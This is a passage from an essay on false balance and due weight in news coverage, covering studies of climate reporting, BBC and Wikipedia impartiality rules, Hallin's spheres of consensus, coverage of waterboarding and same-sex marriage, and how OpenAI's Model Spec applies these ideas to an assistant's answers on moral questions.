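It is harder to say how much of the balanced coverage such efforts caused. Balanced accounts had already been dominant for eight years when the 1998 plan leaked, so the plan can't explain how they began. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute part of the change in 1990 to the growing politicisation of the issue and a small group of sceptics who were already prominent. But counting articles doesn't show why each reporter called a particular source. Boykoff and Boykoff recommended interviewing journalists, which would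 better distinguish industry pressure from haste and deference to the White House.

### How the pattern changed

Maxwell Boykoff followed up the study in 2007 with newspapers from 2003 to 2006, this time including British ones. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) reports that he found American coverage still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but that the divergence declined over the next two years. British newspapers showed no significant divergence.

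McAllister and colleagues then examined 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. They coded 4,856 articles and set aside the 2,194 that expressed no view on what causes climate change. Of the remaining 2,662, about 90 per cent conveyed the scientific consensus. Another 150 articles, or 6 per cent, gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 113 dismissed or played down the human contribution.

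The share of accurate articles was lowest in 2010, at 82 per cent, after the Copenhagen summit and the theft and publication of climate researchers' emails from the University of East Anglia. It was highest in 2015, at 96 per cent. Accuracy varied more between newspapers than between years. Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail* were accurate in only 71 to 73 per cent of articles, while the *Toronto Star* reached 97 per cent. In the *National Post*, articles that dismissed the human contribution outnumbered balanced ones by two to one, so false balance was no longer its main problem.

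The fall from 53 to 6 per cent comes from two studies that are not directly comparable. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, whose writers are free to take sides, and did not include the *Los Angeles Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. They also counted an article as accurate if it took human-caused warming for granted, as one did in reporting a senator's plans for a bill to cut emissions. The best comparison uses the two newspapers that appear in both studies. In the later period, 7 per cent of relevant articles in *The New York Times* and 4 per cent in *The Washington Post* were balanced. The 2004 figure combines four newspapers, so it does not show the exact fall for these two, but differences in coding are unlikely to explain all of the fall.

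McAllister and colleagues counted more than 800 times since 2016 that other researchers had still cited the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem. They recommend that people stop making blanket statements that balanced coverage dominates. They also report that opponents of climate action have increasingly moved from denying the science to attacking particular policies.

More recent counts fit that change, although they measure other things. *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025* (Brooker, 2026) reports that nearly 100 British newspaper editorials opposed stronger climate action that year, more than double the number that supported it. Opposition outnumbered support for the first time in 15 years of monitoring. The newspapers did not deny that climate change exists, and their editorials mostly disputed policy. Because editorials openly take a side, these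 are not examples of false balance. In France, however, Science Feedback, a group that monitors misinformation, counted about 13 cases of climate misinformation a week on 18 television and radio channels in 2025.

### What paired quotations do to readers

False balance can mislead readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested this with the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article presenting both sides, an article presenting only one side, or something unrelated. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

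Those readers had only the article to judge from. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, asked whether the effect would persist if people knew exactly how many experts were on each side. The experiments used films and economics, topics on which Koehler could get real figures for expert opinion.

In the film experiments, participants saw a table of how many critics had given a film positive, mixed and negative reviews, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read excerpts from the most and least favourable reviews, labelled as such. The excerpts gave almost no information beyond the table, but people who read them distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics.

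Across three versions of the experiment, the effects were small to moderate, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest was in the version that made people pay attention to each excerpt by having them rate it. On the website's 100-point scale, the effect could be tiny. In the first version, people who saw only the table rated the good films 35.4 points above the mediocre ones, while people who also read the excerpts rated them 34.3 points above.

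The economics experiment is closer to a news story. Koehler gave 393 people a statement that a panel of leading economists had voted on, along with the percentages who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made people see noticeably less agreement on the statements that economists overwhelmingly supported, but made little difference on the ones that divided them. This interaction explained about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings, after allowing for the experiment's other factors. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

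The effect is modest, but it appeared even though a table on the same screen gave the correct answer. Newspaper readers rarely have such a table. Koehler suggests that people may fail to discount a comment chosen because it was unusual, or may assume an even split when they see two camps. The experiments weren't designed to identify the cause.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result on climate change itself. In three experiments, they found that contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when presented alongside the consensus view and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But when people then read a weight-of-evidence statement explaining what most experts think, this effect disappeared, and some beliefs moved closer to the science than before. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) describes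 the remedy slightly more cautiously, saying that with such a reminder the effects "aren't as strong". In another experiment, *The influence of weight of evidence strategies on audience* (2016), similar statements reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims had created.

These results may be compatible with Koehler's. Koehler found that people who saw the expert count with two opposing comments were somewhat less well informed than people who saw the count alone. A weight-of-evidence statement could leave readers better informed than they were at the start, but worse informed than if they had read the statement without the contrarian's view. That is still a strong argument for including the statement when a journalist has good reason to quote the contrarian.

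Older studies are less consistent. In one that Koehler summarises, mentioning studies with opposite results changed how certain the science seemed, but quoting an expert who disagreed did not reliably do so. In another, conflicting articles raised uncertainty about one topic and lowered it about a second.

It is also unclear how much a more accurate picture of expert opinion changes people's beliefs about the climate or their support for climate policies. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objects that American surveys already showed strong public acceptance of the scientific consensus, so balanced coverage can't have misled people as much as Boykoff and Boykoff thought. But Koehler, writing a decade later, cites polls in which a substantial part of the public didn't believe in man-made warming. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a critique of research on consensus messages, cites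 experiments in which telling people that scientists agree did not change their beliefs about climate change or their support for policies. There is good evidence that false balance distorts readers' impressions of what experts think, but much weaker evidence that it held back climate policy, as Boykoff and Boykoff believe.

### The argument, and where moral questions fit

The case against false balance can be set out as follows:

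The first premise is that the evidence strongly favours one answer to the question, and that people outside the newsroom who are competent to judge the evidence largely agree on that answer.

Premise 2: A reporter who isn't an expert can find out what those people think.

Premise 3: Giving a rival answer a comparable hearing will lead many readers to believe that the evidence or the experts are evenly divided.

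Premise 4: Reporters shouldn't give readers a false belief that they could have foreseen and avoided, unless something more important is at stake.

Conclusion: Unless something more important is at stake, reporters shouldn't give the rival answer a comparable hearing on that question.

Premise 4 leaves room for exceptions, and Koehler mentions in favour of balance that people can now easily choose news that reinforces what they already think. A newspaper that never quotes the other side might lose the readers who most need to hear the evidence. A weight-of-evidence statement partly addresses this worry, because the newspaper can quote a dissenter without suggesting that half the profession agrees with them.

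The experiments support premise 3. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* adds that readers who draw the wrong conclusion may be reasoning sensibly. When a respected broadcaster invites someone to dispute a claim, the invitation is some evidence that the dispute is worth having, and most of the audience cannot check whether it is. This applies to moral questions too. If ChatGPT gave the arguments for and against slavery in the tone it uses for tax rates, a teenager might reasonably infer that thoughtful people are still undecided about slavery.

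Manufactured doubt threatens Premise 2. Surveys cited by McAllister and colleagues have found that about 97 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, and a reporter who can't judge the physics can still learn this. But it is harder to learn when an interest group is training scientists to give the opposite impression.

Premise 1 is difficult to apply to moral questions because it requires evidence and experts outside the newsroom, and these can meet only part of the requirement. Doctors can describe how well they can control pain at the end of life, and officials can count how many people have used an assisted-dying law. If one side of the euthanasia debate gets those facts wrong, an assistant that repeats the error as one perspective among several has committed false balance in the full sense. Climate policy questions can be divided in the same way. If someone asks ChatGPT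 whether their country should ban new petrol cars, it can say without hedging that emissions from cars warm the planet, give the best estimates of what a ban would achieve, and then set out the disagreement over who should bear the cost.

The rest of the euthanasia question fits the climate precedent less well. Suppose a university polled moral philosophers as Koehler's panel polled economists, and 80 per cent favoured legalisation. A newspaper could print the figure, but a religious opponent could reasonably remain unpersuaded. A climate scientist can answer a doubter with temperature records and predictions that the doubter can check whatever their values. Philosophers are good at exposing contradictions and bad arguments, so their opinions deserve some weight, but they have no comparable test to offer someone who starts from different moral premises.

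The overwhelming agreement that slavery is wrong also doesn't satisfy premise 1 the way climate scientists' agreement does, because most people who hold that view didn't get it from specialists with better evidence. An editor who calls a neutral article on slavery falsely balanced is making the moral judgement that the reasons against slavery are far better than any reasons for it. The judgement is correct, but the editor has to defend it with moral reasons, since there is no equivalent of the temperature record to cite.

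## Giving views attention in proportion to their support

An editor who decides that two sides don't deserve equal attention still has to decide how much each should get. The usual answer is due weight, which means giving each view attention in proportion to its support. The BBC and Wikipedia have both written it into their rules, and OpenAI used it in the 2025 Model Spec when it asked the assistant to divide attention by acceptance and evidence. Due weight corrects false balance well in climate reporting, where it is fairly clear what counts as support, but this is much less clear for moral questions.

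### "Due" impartiality at the BBC

British broadcasters have a formal duty of impartiality that American newspapers never had. Documentary magazine traces the BBC's culture of impartiality to the General Strike of 1926 and the Second World War, and its first formal rule to a 1946 agreement with the government that required an impartial daily account of Parliament. The first broad duty of impartiality was imposed in 1954 on the new commercial network, ITV, where politicians feared commercial influence on the news more than political bias.

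The word "due" makes the duty of due impartiality flexible. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, defines impartiality in its *Broadcast Code Section 5* as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject" and to the kind of programme. A presenter can therefore be duly impartial about the shape of the Earth without inviting anyone who thinks it is flat. An earlier edition of the BBC's guidelines added that due impartiality is often more than a balance between opposing viewpoints, and that it doesn't require staff to be detached from "fundamental democratic principles". The current guidelines keep that exemption, and the 2019 edition gave the right to vote, freedom of expression and the rule of law as examples of these principles.

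In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then governed the corporation, published a review of the BBC's science coverage by Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London. Jones thought the coverage was generally good but found that programme-makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly, despite the flexibility they had, and gave fringe opinions too much attention. He illustrated this with a joke about a programme in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an activist says they make five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is about four and a half but the debate goes on.

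The BBC sent nearly 200 senior staff to workshops on false balance, with mixed results. In 2017 its main morning radio programme, *Today*, let Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, claim unchallenged that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The following year, Ofcom found that the BBC had broken its rules.

In September 2018 the BBC's head of news sent staff guidance on climate change, which the website Carbon Brief published. The BBC told journalists that they didn't need to interview people who deny that the climate is changing, just as a sports programme doesn't need a guest who disputes the score of a finished match. They could still invite sceptics to argue about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. Boykoff and Boykoff had missed this distinction when they counted balanced stories about climate policy as failures.

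Referendum coverage is harder to divide this way, because campaigners mix factual claims with political ones. Prosser's *BBC issues editorial guidelines for EU referendum* (2016) explains that before the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, the BBC told staff to aim for a "broad balance" between the two sides, normally over each week of the campaign for daily programmes. It ruled out using a mathematical formula or a stopwatch. Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?* objects that the BBC gave the impression that both sides had sound economic reasons, although very few economists thought they did.

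The BBC was measuring support among voters, while its critic was measuring it among economists. Voters split 52 to 48, so a broad balance between the campaigns was close to proportional. Economists were far from evenly split. The BBC could have given the campaigns similar airtime and still told listeners, whenever a campaigner made an economic claim, how few economists agreed. It would have needed to use both measures of support in the same programme and know which one applied to each statement.

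In a more recent dispute, neither side had a figure to cite. Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards, wrote a memo criticising its coverage, including a film about Donald Trump. According to Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump*, Prescott seems to have thought that the BBC should also have commissioned an "equally aggressive" look at Kamala Harris. The article calls this a bizarre notion of equivalence, arguing that Trump's behaviour was unusual enough to deserve special scrutiny. The head of BBC News and the director-general resigned over the memo. Prescott later told a House of Commons committee that he would have acted in exactly the same way if the BBC had misrepresented Harris.

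The BBC has since given impartiality more prominence, if anything. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the guidelines in force since September 2025 cover impartiality before accuracy. The order shouldn't matter much, because a programme that misleads people about the state of the evidence is neither accurate nor duly impartial. Outside regulation is also expanding from programmes to text. Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* follows from a December 2025 change that requires the regulator to set standards, including impartiality, for what the BBC publishes online.

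### Wikipedia's answer to the question of measurement

Wikipedia's volunteer editors often disagree and have no chief editor to settle their arguments, so they need a rule they can apply without first agreeing about the subject. Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy says an article should represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Jimmy Wales, one of the founders, suggested a rough test in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should easily find it in a standard reference work. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. A view held by a tiny minority doesn't belong in the article, though it may get an article of its own.

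Wikipedia is more explicit than the BBC about how to measure support for a view. Editors are supposed to consider how common the view is in reliable sources and ignore how common it is among the public or among themselves. On the economics of leaving the European Union, this rule would have given economists' views more weight than voters' views.

Wikipedia tells its editors not to write that genocide is evil, though they may write that a named person has described it as evil. This lets Wikipedia apply due weight in every article, because no article has to make a moral claim in Wikipedia's own voice. OpenAI, by contrast, says its assistant should state plainly that genocide is wrong.

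The two documents are otherwise similar. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the core of its approach as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", which could also serve as a summary of Wikipedia's policy, although OpenAI doesn't mention Wikipedia in that passage.

AI models disagree on how to apply such a rule. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave four of them a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's, including the requirement to present significant views proportionally. The models rated 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. DeepSeek's model judged 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral, while Anthropic's Claude judged 25 per cent neutral. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated 200 of the ratings with each model,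 about 86 per cent were exactly the same. The models may have absorbed Wikipedia's standard in training, or the written definition may have had little effect on them.

Proportion was only one part of that definition, so the experiment doesn't test due weight alone. All four models, even Grok, did agree that Grokipedia was the less neutral of the two, though Grok's margin was small. A shared rule seems to help more in comparing two texts than in deciding whether a single text is neutral enough, which is what a model has to do when it answers a question about ethics.

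### A president's tweet on *BBC Breakfast*

The BBC had to apply its rule to a moral matter in 2019, after Trump tweeted in July that several congresswomen of colour should "go back" to the places they came from. According to Mayhew (2019), in *BBC director steps in to overturn Naga Munchetty complaint ruling*, many people condemned the tweet as racist. Naga Munchetty and Dan Walker discussed it on *BBC Breakfast* on 17 July. The Press and Journal quotes Munchetty saying that whenever someone had told her, as a woman of colour, to go back to where she came from, it was "embedded in racism". She added that she wasn't accusing anyone of anything.

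In September, the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit partly upheld a viewer's complaint. The unit accepted that Munchetty could describe her own experience but decided that her comments as a whole had gone further than the guidelines allowed. After a public outcry, the director-general, Tony Hall, reviewed the ruling himself and reversed it. In an email to staff, quoted in The New European's *BBC director general reverses complaint about Naga Munchetty*, he wrote, "Racism is racism and the BBC is not impartial on the topic."

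Ofcom received ten complaints about the programme and the unit's decision. *Conversational exchange between two BBC Breakfast presenters during a broadcast* (Wilkins, 2019) reports two more about Hall's reversal. Ofcom decided that the exchange had not broken its impartiality rules, but criticised the BBC for a lack of transparency in handling complaints.

Hall's statement is true, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint. The difficulty was how far a presenter could go in applying the principle that racism is wrong to a president's tweet when his supporters denied that the tweet was racist. Nobody at the BBC had argued that presenters should be neutral about the principle itself. Hall also gave a narrower reason, that Munchetty's words weren't enough to justify upholding even part of the complaint. That reason would have been sufficient without the general statement about racism, but it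 gives less guidance for later cases.

Neither the BBC's complaints unit nor Hall tried to work out what share of the public thought the tweet racist and allot airtime accordingly. The BBC relied on a principle it regarded as settled rather than on due weight. OpenAI's exception for fundamental human rights violations has the same problem. It lets the assistant say that ethnic persecution is wrong, but doesn't settle how it should answer a user who asks whether a current government's deportation policy is an example of it.

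### Measuring support for the death penalty

The rule of proportion is supposed to apply to most moral questions, since most do not concern principles that the BBC or OpenAI regards as settled. Suppose a writer has 600 words for the arguments about capital punishment and wants to divide them in proportion to each view's support. The writer could draw on at least three sources of figures.

In October 2025 the polling company Gallup found that 52 per cent of American adults favoured the death penalty for murder and 44 per cent opposed it. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran among professional philosophers, found that about 75 per cent considered capital punishment impermissible or leaned that way, and about 18 per cent considered it permissible. Amnesty International counted 145 countries that had abolished the death penalty in law or practice by the end of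 2024, and 54 that retained it. The table leaves out people who gave no clear answer and rounds to the nearest five words.

| Measure | In favour | Against | Words in favour | Words against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 52% | 44% | 325 | 275 |
| Philosophers | about 18% | about 75% | 115 | 485 |
| Countries | 54 | 145 | 165 | 435 |
| Population of those countries | about two thirds | about one third | 400 | 200 |

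The last row uses the same laws as the row above but counts people instead of governments. China, India, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan all retain the death penalty, so most of the world's people live in countries that have it. Counting people instead of countries reduces the opponents' space from 435 words to 200.

Smaller choices also change the proportions. Amnesty's 145 includes countries that still have the death penalty in law but no longer use it. If the writer counts only countries that have abolished it for all crimes, the number falls to 113, and supporters get about 260 words instead of 165. Gallup's result also depends on the question's wording. When Gallup offered life imprisonment without parole as an alternative in 2019, 60 per cent preferred that and 36 per cent chose the death penalty.

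The figures don't measure the same opinion. A philosopher may think the death penalty is permissible in principle but oppose it in practice because courts make mistakes. A government may have abolished it to join the Council of Europe, although most of its citizens wanted to keep it.

Each measure has a sensible use. A newspaper covering a state ballot on abolition should probably pay most attention to voters, and a textbook on the ethics of punishment should draw on what philosophers have published. Someone writing about international law needs to know what governments do. But a person who types "is the death penalty wrong?" into ChatGPT may want any of these, or none. OpenAI also cannot easily use opinion in each user's own country as the measure, because it has promised not to let localisation override its default of objectivity.

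### Acceptance and evidential support

OpenAI's phrase "level of acceptance and evidential support" seems to let evidence correct for popularity, and for part of the death penalty debate it does. Many supporters believe that executions deter murder, but in 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of studies and concluded that they couldn't show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. An assistant should report that finding, however many people believe in deterrence. It should be equally direct about wrongful convictions, since about 200 people sentenced to death in the United States since 1973 have later been exonerated.

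No study could show whether a murderer deserves to die. Combining evidence with acceptance therefore achieves less than it appears to, because acceptance should not influence the factual claims and is the only standard left for the moral ones. On the moral part of the question, the suspicion in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that popular opinion determines attention would be correct.

"Evidential support" could instead mean the quality of the arguments for a view. The philosophers' survey would then be the natural measure, since philosophers assess moral arguments for a living, but it is weak evidence about the arguments. It doesn't show whether philosophers changed their minds because of the arguments or held the opinion before they entered the field. A supporter of the death penalty could reply that philosophy departments attract people who already oppose it.

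OpenAI's examples don't follow any of these measures closely. Its approved answer on taxing the wealthy has 54 words on the arguments for and 64 on the arguments against, although polls usually find that most Americans want higher taxes on the rich. The answer looks much more like ordinary balance, which may be a better way to handle such a question but isn't the rule OpenAI wrote.

### For and against proportion

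The best defence of proportionality is that the measures agree on the most important decision, whether to include a view. In every row of the table, both sides get at least 115 words, enough to state a serious argument, so no measure would justify leaving either side out. In a similar table for slavery, the defence of slavery would get close to nothing in every row, because no country's law permits slavery and hardly anyone in a poll would defend it. A writer who uses proportion only to decide which views to include, and not to set exact ratios, can often avoid choosing a measure. The BBC's refusal to use a stopwatch fits this use of proportion.

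Giving views attention in proportion to their support also protects readers from the writer's bias. A writer who chooses arguments for a short answer on their merits will tend to find more merit on one side. An outsider can check a claim about what philosophers or voters think, and can complain if the article doesn't reflect it. It is much harder to check whether the writer judged the arguments well. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, would struggle to edit the article on abortion if they first had to agree on the ethics of it.

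However, the number of people who accept a moral argument is a poor guide to how good it is. Majorities have been badly wrong about moral questions before, and a new moral argument always starts with few supporters. If it gets little attention as a result, it may stay unpopular because few people hear it. Moral reformers can't win people over with measurements, so they depend more than dissenting scientists on getting a hearing.

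Measures of support for a moral view can differ widely. In the PhilPapers Survey, about 45 per cent of philosophers thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while Gallup found in 2023 that about 5 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian or vegan. Diet isn't the same as moral opinion, since some people eat meat and feel guilty about it, but the gap is so wide that an assistant would give the case against meat either half of its answer or a brief mention at the end, depending on which measure it used.

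An assistant could avoid some of this by stating how much support each view has, instead of matching the length of each argument to that support. If asked about eating meat, it could say that most people do it and that nearly half of philosophers in one survey thought it was wrong. It could then give the strongest argument on each side at whatever length the argument needs. OpenAI's 2025 text leaves room for such an answer because it lets the assistant explain its interpretation and assumptions on subjective questions, which could include whose opinions it has counted.

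## Who decides that a question is settled

The rule of due weight keeps the defence of slavery out of a modern article because hardly anyone accepts that defence. The same rule would have given slaveholders several columns in an American newspaper of 1850. Editors stopped treating the question as open at some point between then and now, and most never announced the change. Scholars who have studied such decisions find that journalists often follow the lead of politicians.

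### Hallin's three spheres

Daniel Hallin, a scholar of political communication, studied American reporting on the Vietnam War in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986). He found that reporters mostly accepted the government's account in the early years, and became more critical as officials and members of Congress began to disagree with one another. Supporters of the war, by contrast, often blamed journalists for the defeat. In *The Media and War*, an interview about the book, Hallin describes their belief that Americans turned against the war because they saw its horror on television every night.

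Hallin drew one circle inside another. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, which contains the values that journalists assume everyone shares, such as motherhood and apple pie. Journalists feel no duty to find opposing views on these and may openly celebrate them. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and debates in Congress. Journalists feel bound to be detached about these subjects and to balance the main sides. Outside both is the sphere of deviance, which contains people and opinions that mainstream politics considers unworthy of a hearing. Journalists feel free to ignore, expose or condemn them.

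Riverton's newspaper would give balanced coverage to Mayor Marsh's and Councillor Reyes's opposing views on closing the pool. It would report a lifeguard's rescue of a child as good news, without looking for a critic. If a resident proposed admitting only white swimmers, the paper would either ignore him or cover the proposal as a scandal.

Rosen (2009), a press critic at New York University, brought the diagram to a wider audience. Rosen writes that journalists recognise legitimate debate as their normal territory but rarely notice that they also decide what belongs in it. Rosen considers that decision political and thinks arguing with journalists about the politics of their work is unproductive because they don't see that they are making it. For example, a reader might complain that a paper left a view out of the debate, and the editor might reply that the debate it printed was fair.

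Hallin's diagram describes what journalists do but can't show that they are right to do it. An opinion may be in the sphere of consensus because the reasons for it are overwhelming, or because nobody powerful has questioned it.

### Whose disagreement counts

*Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) gives a more exact account of where the debate begins and ends. In it, W. Lance Bennett proposes that journalists "index" the news to the government, so that the range of views in a story follows the range of views among officials. He tested this on four years of *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The coverage followed the debate in government and had little relation to public opinion.

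Under indexing, a reporter covering the contras quotes plenty of opponents while members of Congress are fighting the president over contra funding. When those members give up, opposition fades from the news, even if the public is as hostile to the policy as before. The reporter may just have fewer people to call whose opinions could affect the outcome, and hasn't decided that the opponents were wrong.

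Following officials' disagreements is a defensible way to cover a legislature, because voters choose many of the officials and the reporter doesn't have to rely on personal opinion. Bennett accepted that officials should generally have a privileged voice, but made exceptions for cases where official debate leaves out a stable majority of the public or where the officials' own conduct is in doubt.

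One newspaper's coverage of one policy is a narrow test, though Hallin's findings on Vietnam agree with its result. Bennett later returned to the subject with Regina Lawrence and Steven Livingston in *When the Press Fails*, a book about the Iraq war and its aftermath. They note that many scholars had observed that the war was helping terrorists to recruit long before the president's own intelligence agencies concluded the same. An editor who waited for officials to disagree before taking the point seriously would have taken it up much later than those scholars did.

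Indexing is a particularly poor guide to moral questions. If both parties in a legislature accept an injustice, they won't argue about it, and a reporter who follows them will find no controversy to cover.

### The Model Spec on Hallin's diagram

OpenAI's rules for moral questions, in their 2025 wording, match two of Hallin's spheres fairly well.

| What OpenAI asked for | Nearest sphere | Where the match fails |
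|---|---|---|
| No stance on most moral questions, such as euthanasia | Legitimate controversy | The rule doesn't depend on whether politicians disagree |
| A clear statement that genocide and slavery are wrong | Consensus | The test is whether a practice violates fundamental rights, and such a practice can be popular |
| A plain "yes" to celebrating Independence Day | Consensus | ChatGPT has users in countries that don't share the holiday |
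| Discussion of any topic, and arguments for unpopular positions on request | None | Journalists exclude or condemn views in the sphere of deviance |

Independence Day is the closest fit because celebrating it is largely uncontroversial in the United States. OpenAI's approved answer presents the celebration as harmless and includes no critic, much like a local paper's coverage on 4 July.

Genocide fits less well. Hallin's sphere of consensus contains whatever a society's journalists assume everyone believes, which in some societies has included the belief that a minority is inferior. OpenAI's exception uses a moral test that doesn't depend on what people in a country believe.

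The sphere of deviance has no real counterpart in the Model Spec. OpenAI forbids help with some harmful acts, but it doesn't want the assistant to shun people for their opinions. In one example from OpenAI (2025), a user who shows no distress says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply suggests "exploring both sides" and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. No newspaper would treat that belief as worth discussing. A newspaper also wouldn't print a letter defending slavery. The assistant should tell the letter's author that slavery is wrong, but it could still explain, if asked, how planters defended it.

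### How newspapers stopped calling waterboarding torture

Newspapers can also reopen a question they had treated as settled. In waterboarding, an interrogator makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, usually by pouring water over a cloth on his face. The CIA used it on suspected terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not torture.

*Torture at Times* (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010), a study by Harvard students, examined how the four American newspapers with the highest circulation had described waterboarding since 1901. The students also searched for older names, such as "the water cure", and coded 668 articles, recording the newspapers' own wording separately from quotations of other people. The table gives the news articles that called waterboarding torture or directly implied that it was.

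| Newspaper | Period | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1901–1925 | 10 of 84 | 11.9% |
| | 1931–1999 | 44 of 54 | 81.5% |
| | 2002–2008 | 2 of 143 | 1.4% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 1901–early May 1902 | 7 of 11 | 63.6% |
| | Late May 1902–1917 | 1 of 32 | 3.1% |
| | 1935–2001 | 26 of 27 | 96.3% |
| | 2006–2008 | 3 of 63 | 4.8% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 2005–2008 | 1 of 63 | 1.6% |
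| *USA Today* | 2004–2008 | 0 of 18 | 0% |

Reporters replaced the word "torture" with milder ones. *The New York Times* preferred "harsh" and *USA Today* preferred "controversial". Two recent *New York Times* articles did call waterboarding torture, but one of them was about Chile. The only recent *Wall Street Journal* article to do so was about communist East Germany.

Over the whole period, *The New York Times* called the practice torture in 28 of 33 articles about other countries' use of it, but in only 16 of 208 about American use. The *Los Angeles Times* did so in 21 of 23 articles about other countries' use and 9 of 79 about American use.

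Desai and colleagues conclude that the newspapers abandoned an almost century-long consensus that waterboarding was torture. Their own data make this conclusion too strong. Much of the early coverage concerned the war in the Philippines, where American soldiers used the water cure on Filipinos, and *The New York Times* rarely called it torture then either. Even excluding articles on the War on Terror, the *Times* used or implied the word in only 15 of 75 articles about American waterboarding. It consistently called the practice torture during the decades when most of the coverage was about its use by non-Americans.

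Desai and colleagues say their study can't show why the wording changed. Clark Hoyt, then the public editor of *The New York Times*, suggested that journalists and editors had chosen their words deliberately, perhaps to stay neutral in a national debate. According to a report quoted in emptywheel's *The Gray Lady Waited Three Years to Quote People Calling Torture Torture*, the *Times* acknowledged that political circumstances had played a role. The blog's author considers the policy cowardly.

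A better defence is that torture is a crime, so a reporter who uses the word accuses particular officials of committing one. A reporter can instead describe what the interrogators did and quote people who call it torture, as 30 of the 66 *New York Times* articles with milder wording did. But the *Times* was much less cautious when the interrogators were foreign. Most of the quotations also came late, in 2007 and 2008, with Senator John McCain the most common source in the *Times*. McCain belonged to the president's party, and his dissent gave reporters the kind of official disagreement that, according to Bennett's theory, they wait for.

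The opinion pages of *The New York Times* kept calling waterboarding torture about half the time. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that editors privately believed it was torture while their news pages avoided saying so. That inference is weak because the people who write the paper's editorials don't run its newsroom. It also doesn't fit *The Wall Street Journal*, where only 1 of 38 opinion pieces called waterboarding torture or implied that it was.

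*The New York Times* gradually returned to the word "torture". A later study of 48 outlets, described in The Huffington Post's *Torture and the Times*, found that the paper used "torture" 60.4 per cent of the time and euphemisms the rest. Verdict's *The Reclamation of Torture* (2014) recounts that the *Times*'s executive editor announced in August 2014 that the paper would call the CIA interrogations torture. President Obama had used the word about them a few days earlier.

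Throughout these years, the Bush administration agreed that torture was wrong and said the United States didn't do it. The principle stayed in the sphere of consensus while officials disputed whether it applied, much as Trump's supporters did over the tweet discussed on *BBC Breakfast*. If ChatGPT had existed in 2004, it could have followed OpenAI's rule by saying plainly that torture is wrong, and still described waterboarding as a "harsh" technique that people disagree about.

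### How same-sex marriage stopped being a two-sided story

Pew Research Center's *News Coverage Conveys Strong Momentum for Same-Sex Marriage* (2013) documents coverage of a question that was becoming settled. Pew examined 488 stories from 18 March to 12 May 2013, when the Supreme Court was hearing two cases on same-sex marriage. It classed a story as supportive if statements in favour outnumbered statements against by at least two to one, and as opposed if the reverse was true.

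By that measure, 47 per cent of stories were supportive, 9 per cent were opposed and 44 per cent were mixed or neutral. The public was much more evenly divided, with 51 per cent in favour of legal same-sex marriage and 42 per cent against. News reports leaned towards support as much as opinion pieces did. Even Fox News, whose stories were mostly mixed, had more supportive stories than opposed ones.

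The conservative website Townhall reported the figures under the headline *New Study Finds Media Bias in Gay Marriage Coverage* (2013). The Week's *Is the momentum for gay marriage real, or just media hype?* discusses a milder complaint, that journalists were presenting a change in public opinion as further along than it was.

Pew's breakdown by subject suggests that part of the gap came from the events being covered rather than from reporters' opinions. Of the stories about the Supreme Court arguments, where lawyers spoke for both sides, 67 per cent were mixed. Of the stories about public figures announcing their position, 67 per cent were supportive, because most of the announcements were. Ten Democratic senators and the Republican Rob Portman came out in favour in the first months of that year. Reporters who covered each announcement as news, without calling an opponent, would have produced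 a one-sided total even if they had no view on marriage. This is another example of indexing, because the coverage followed politicians who were mostly moving in one direction.

But some journalists had decided the question was settled. In February 2013 *The Washington Post*'s ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, published an exchange between a reader who wanted fairer treatment of conservatives and a reporter at the paper. The reporter called gay rights the civil rights issue of the time and asked whether newspapers should also make room for people who oppose interracial marriage. By the reporter's reasoning, a two-sided story about same-sex marriage was false balance.

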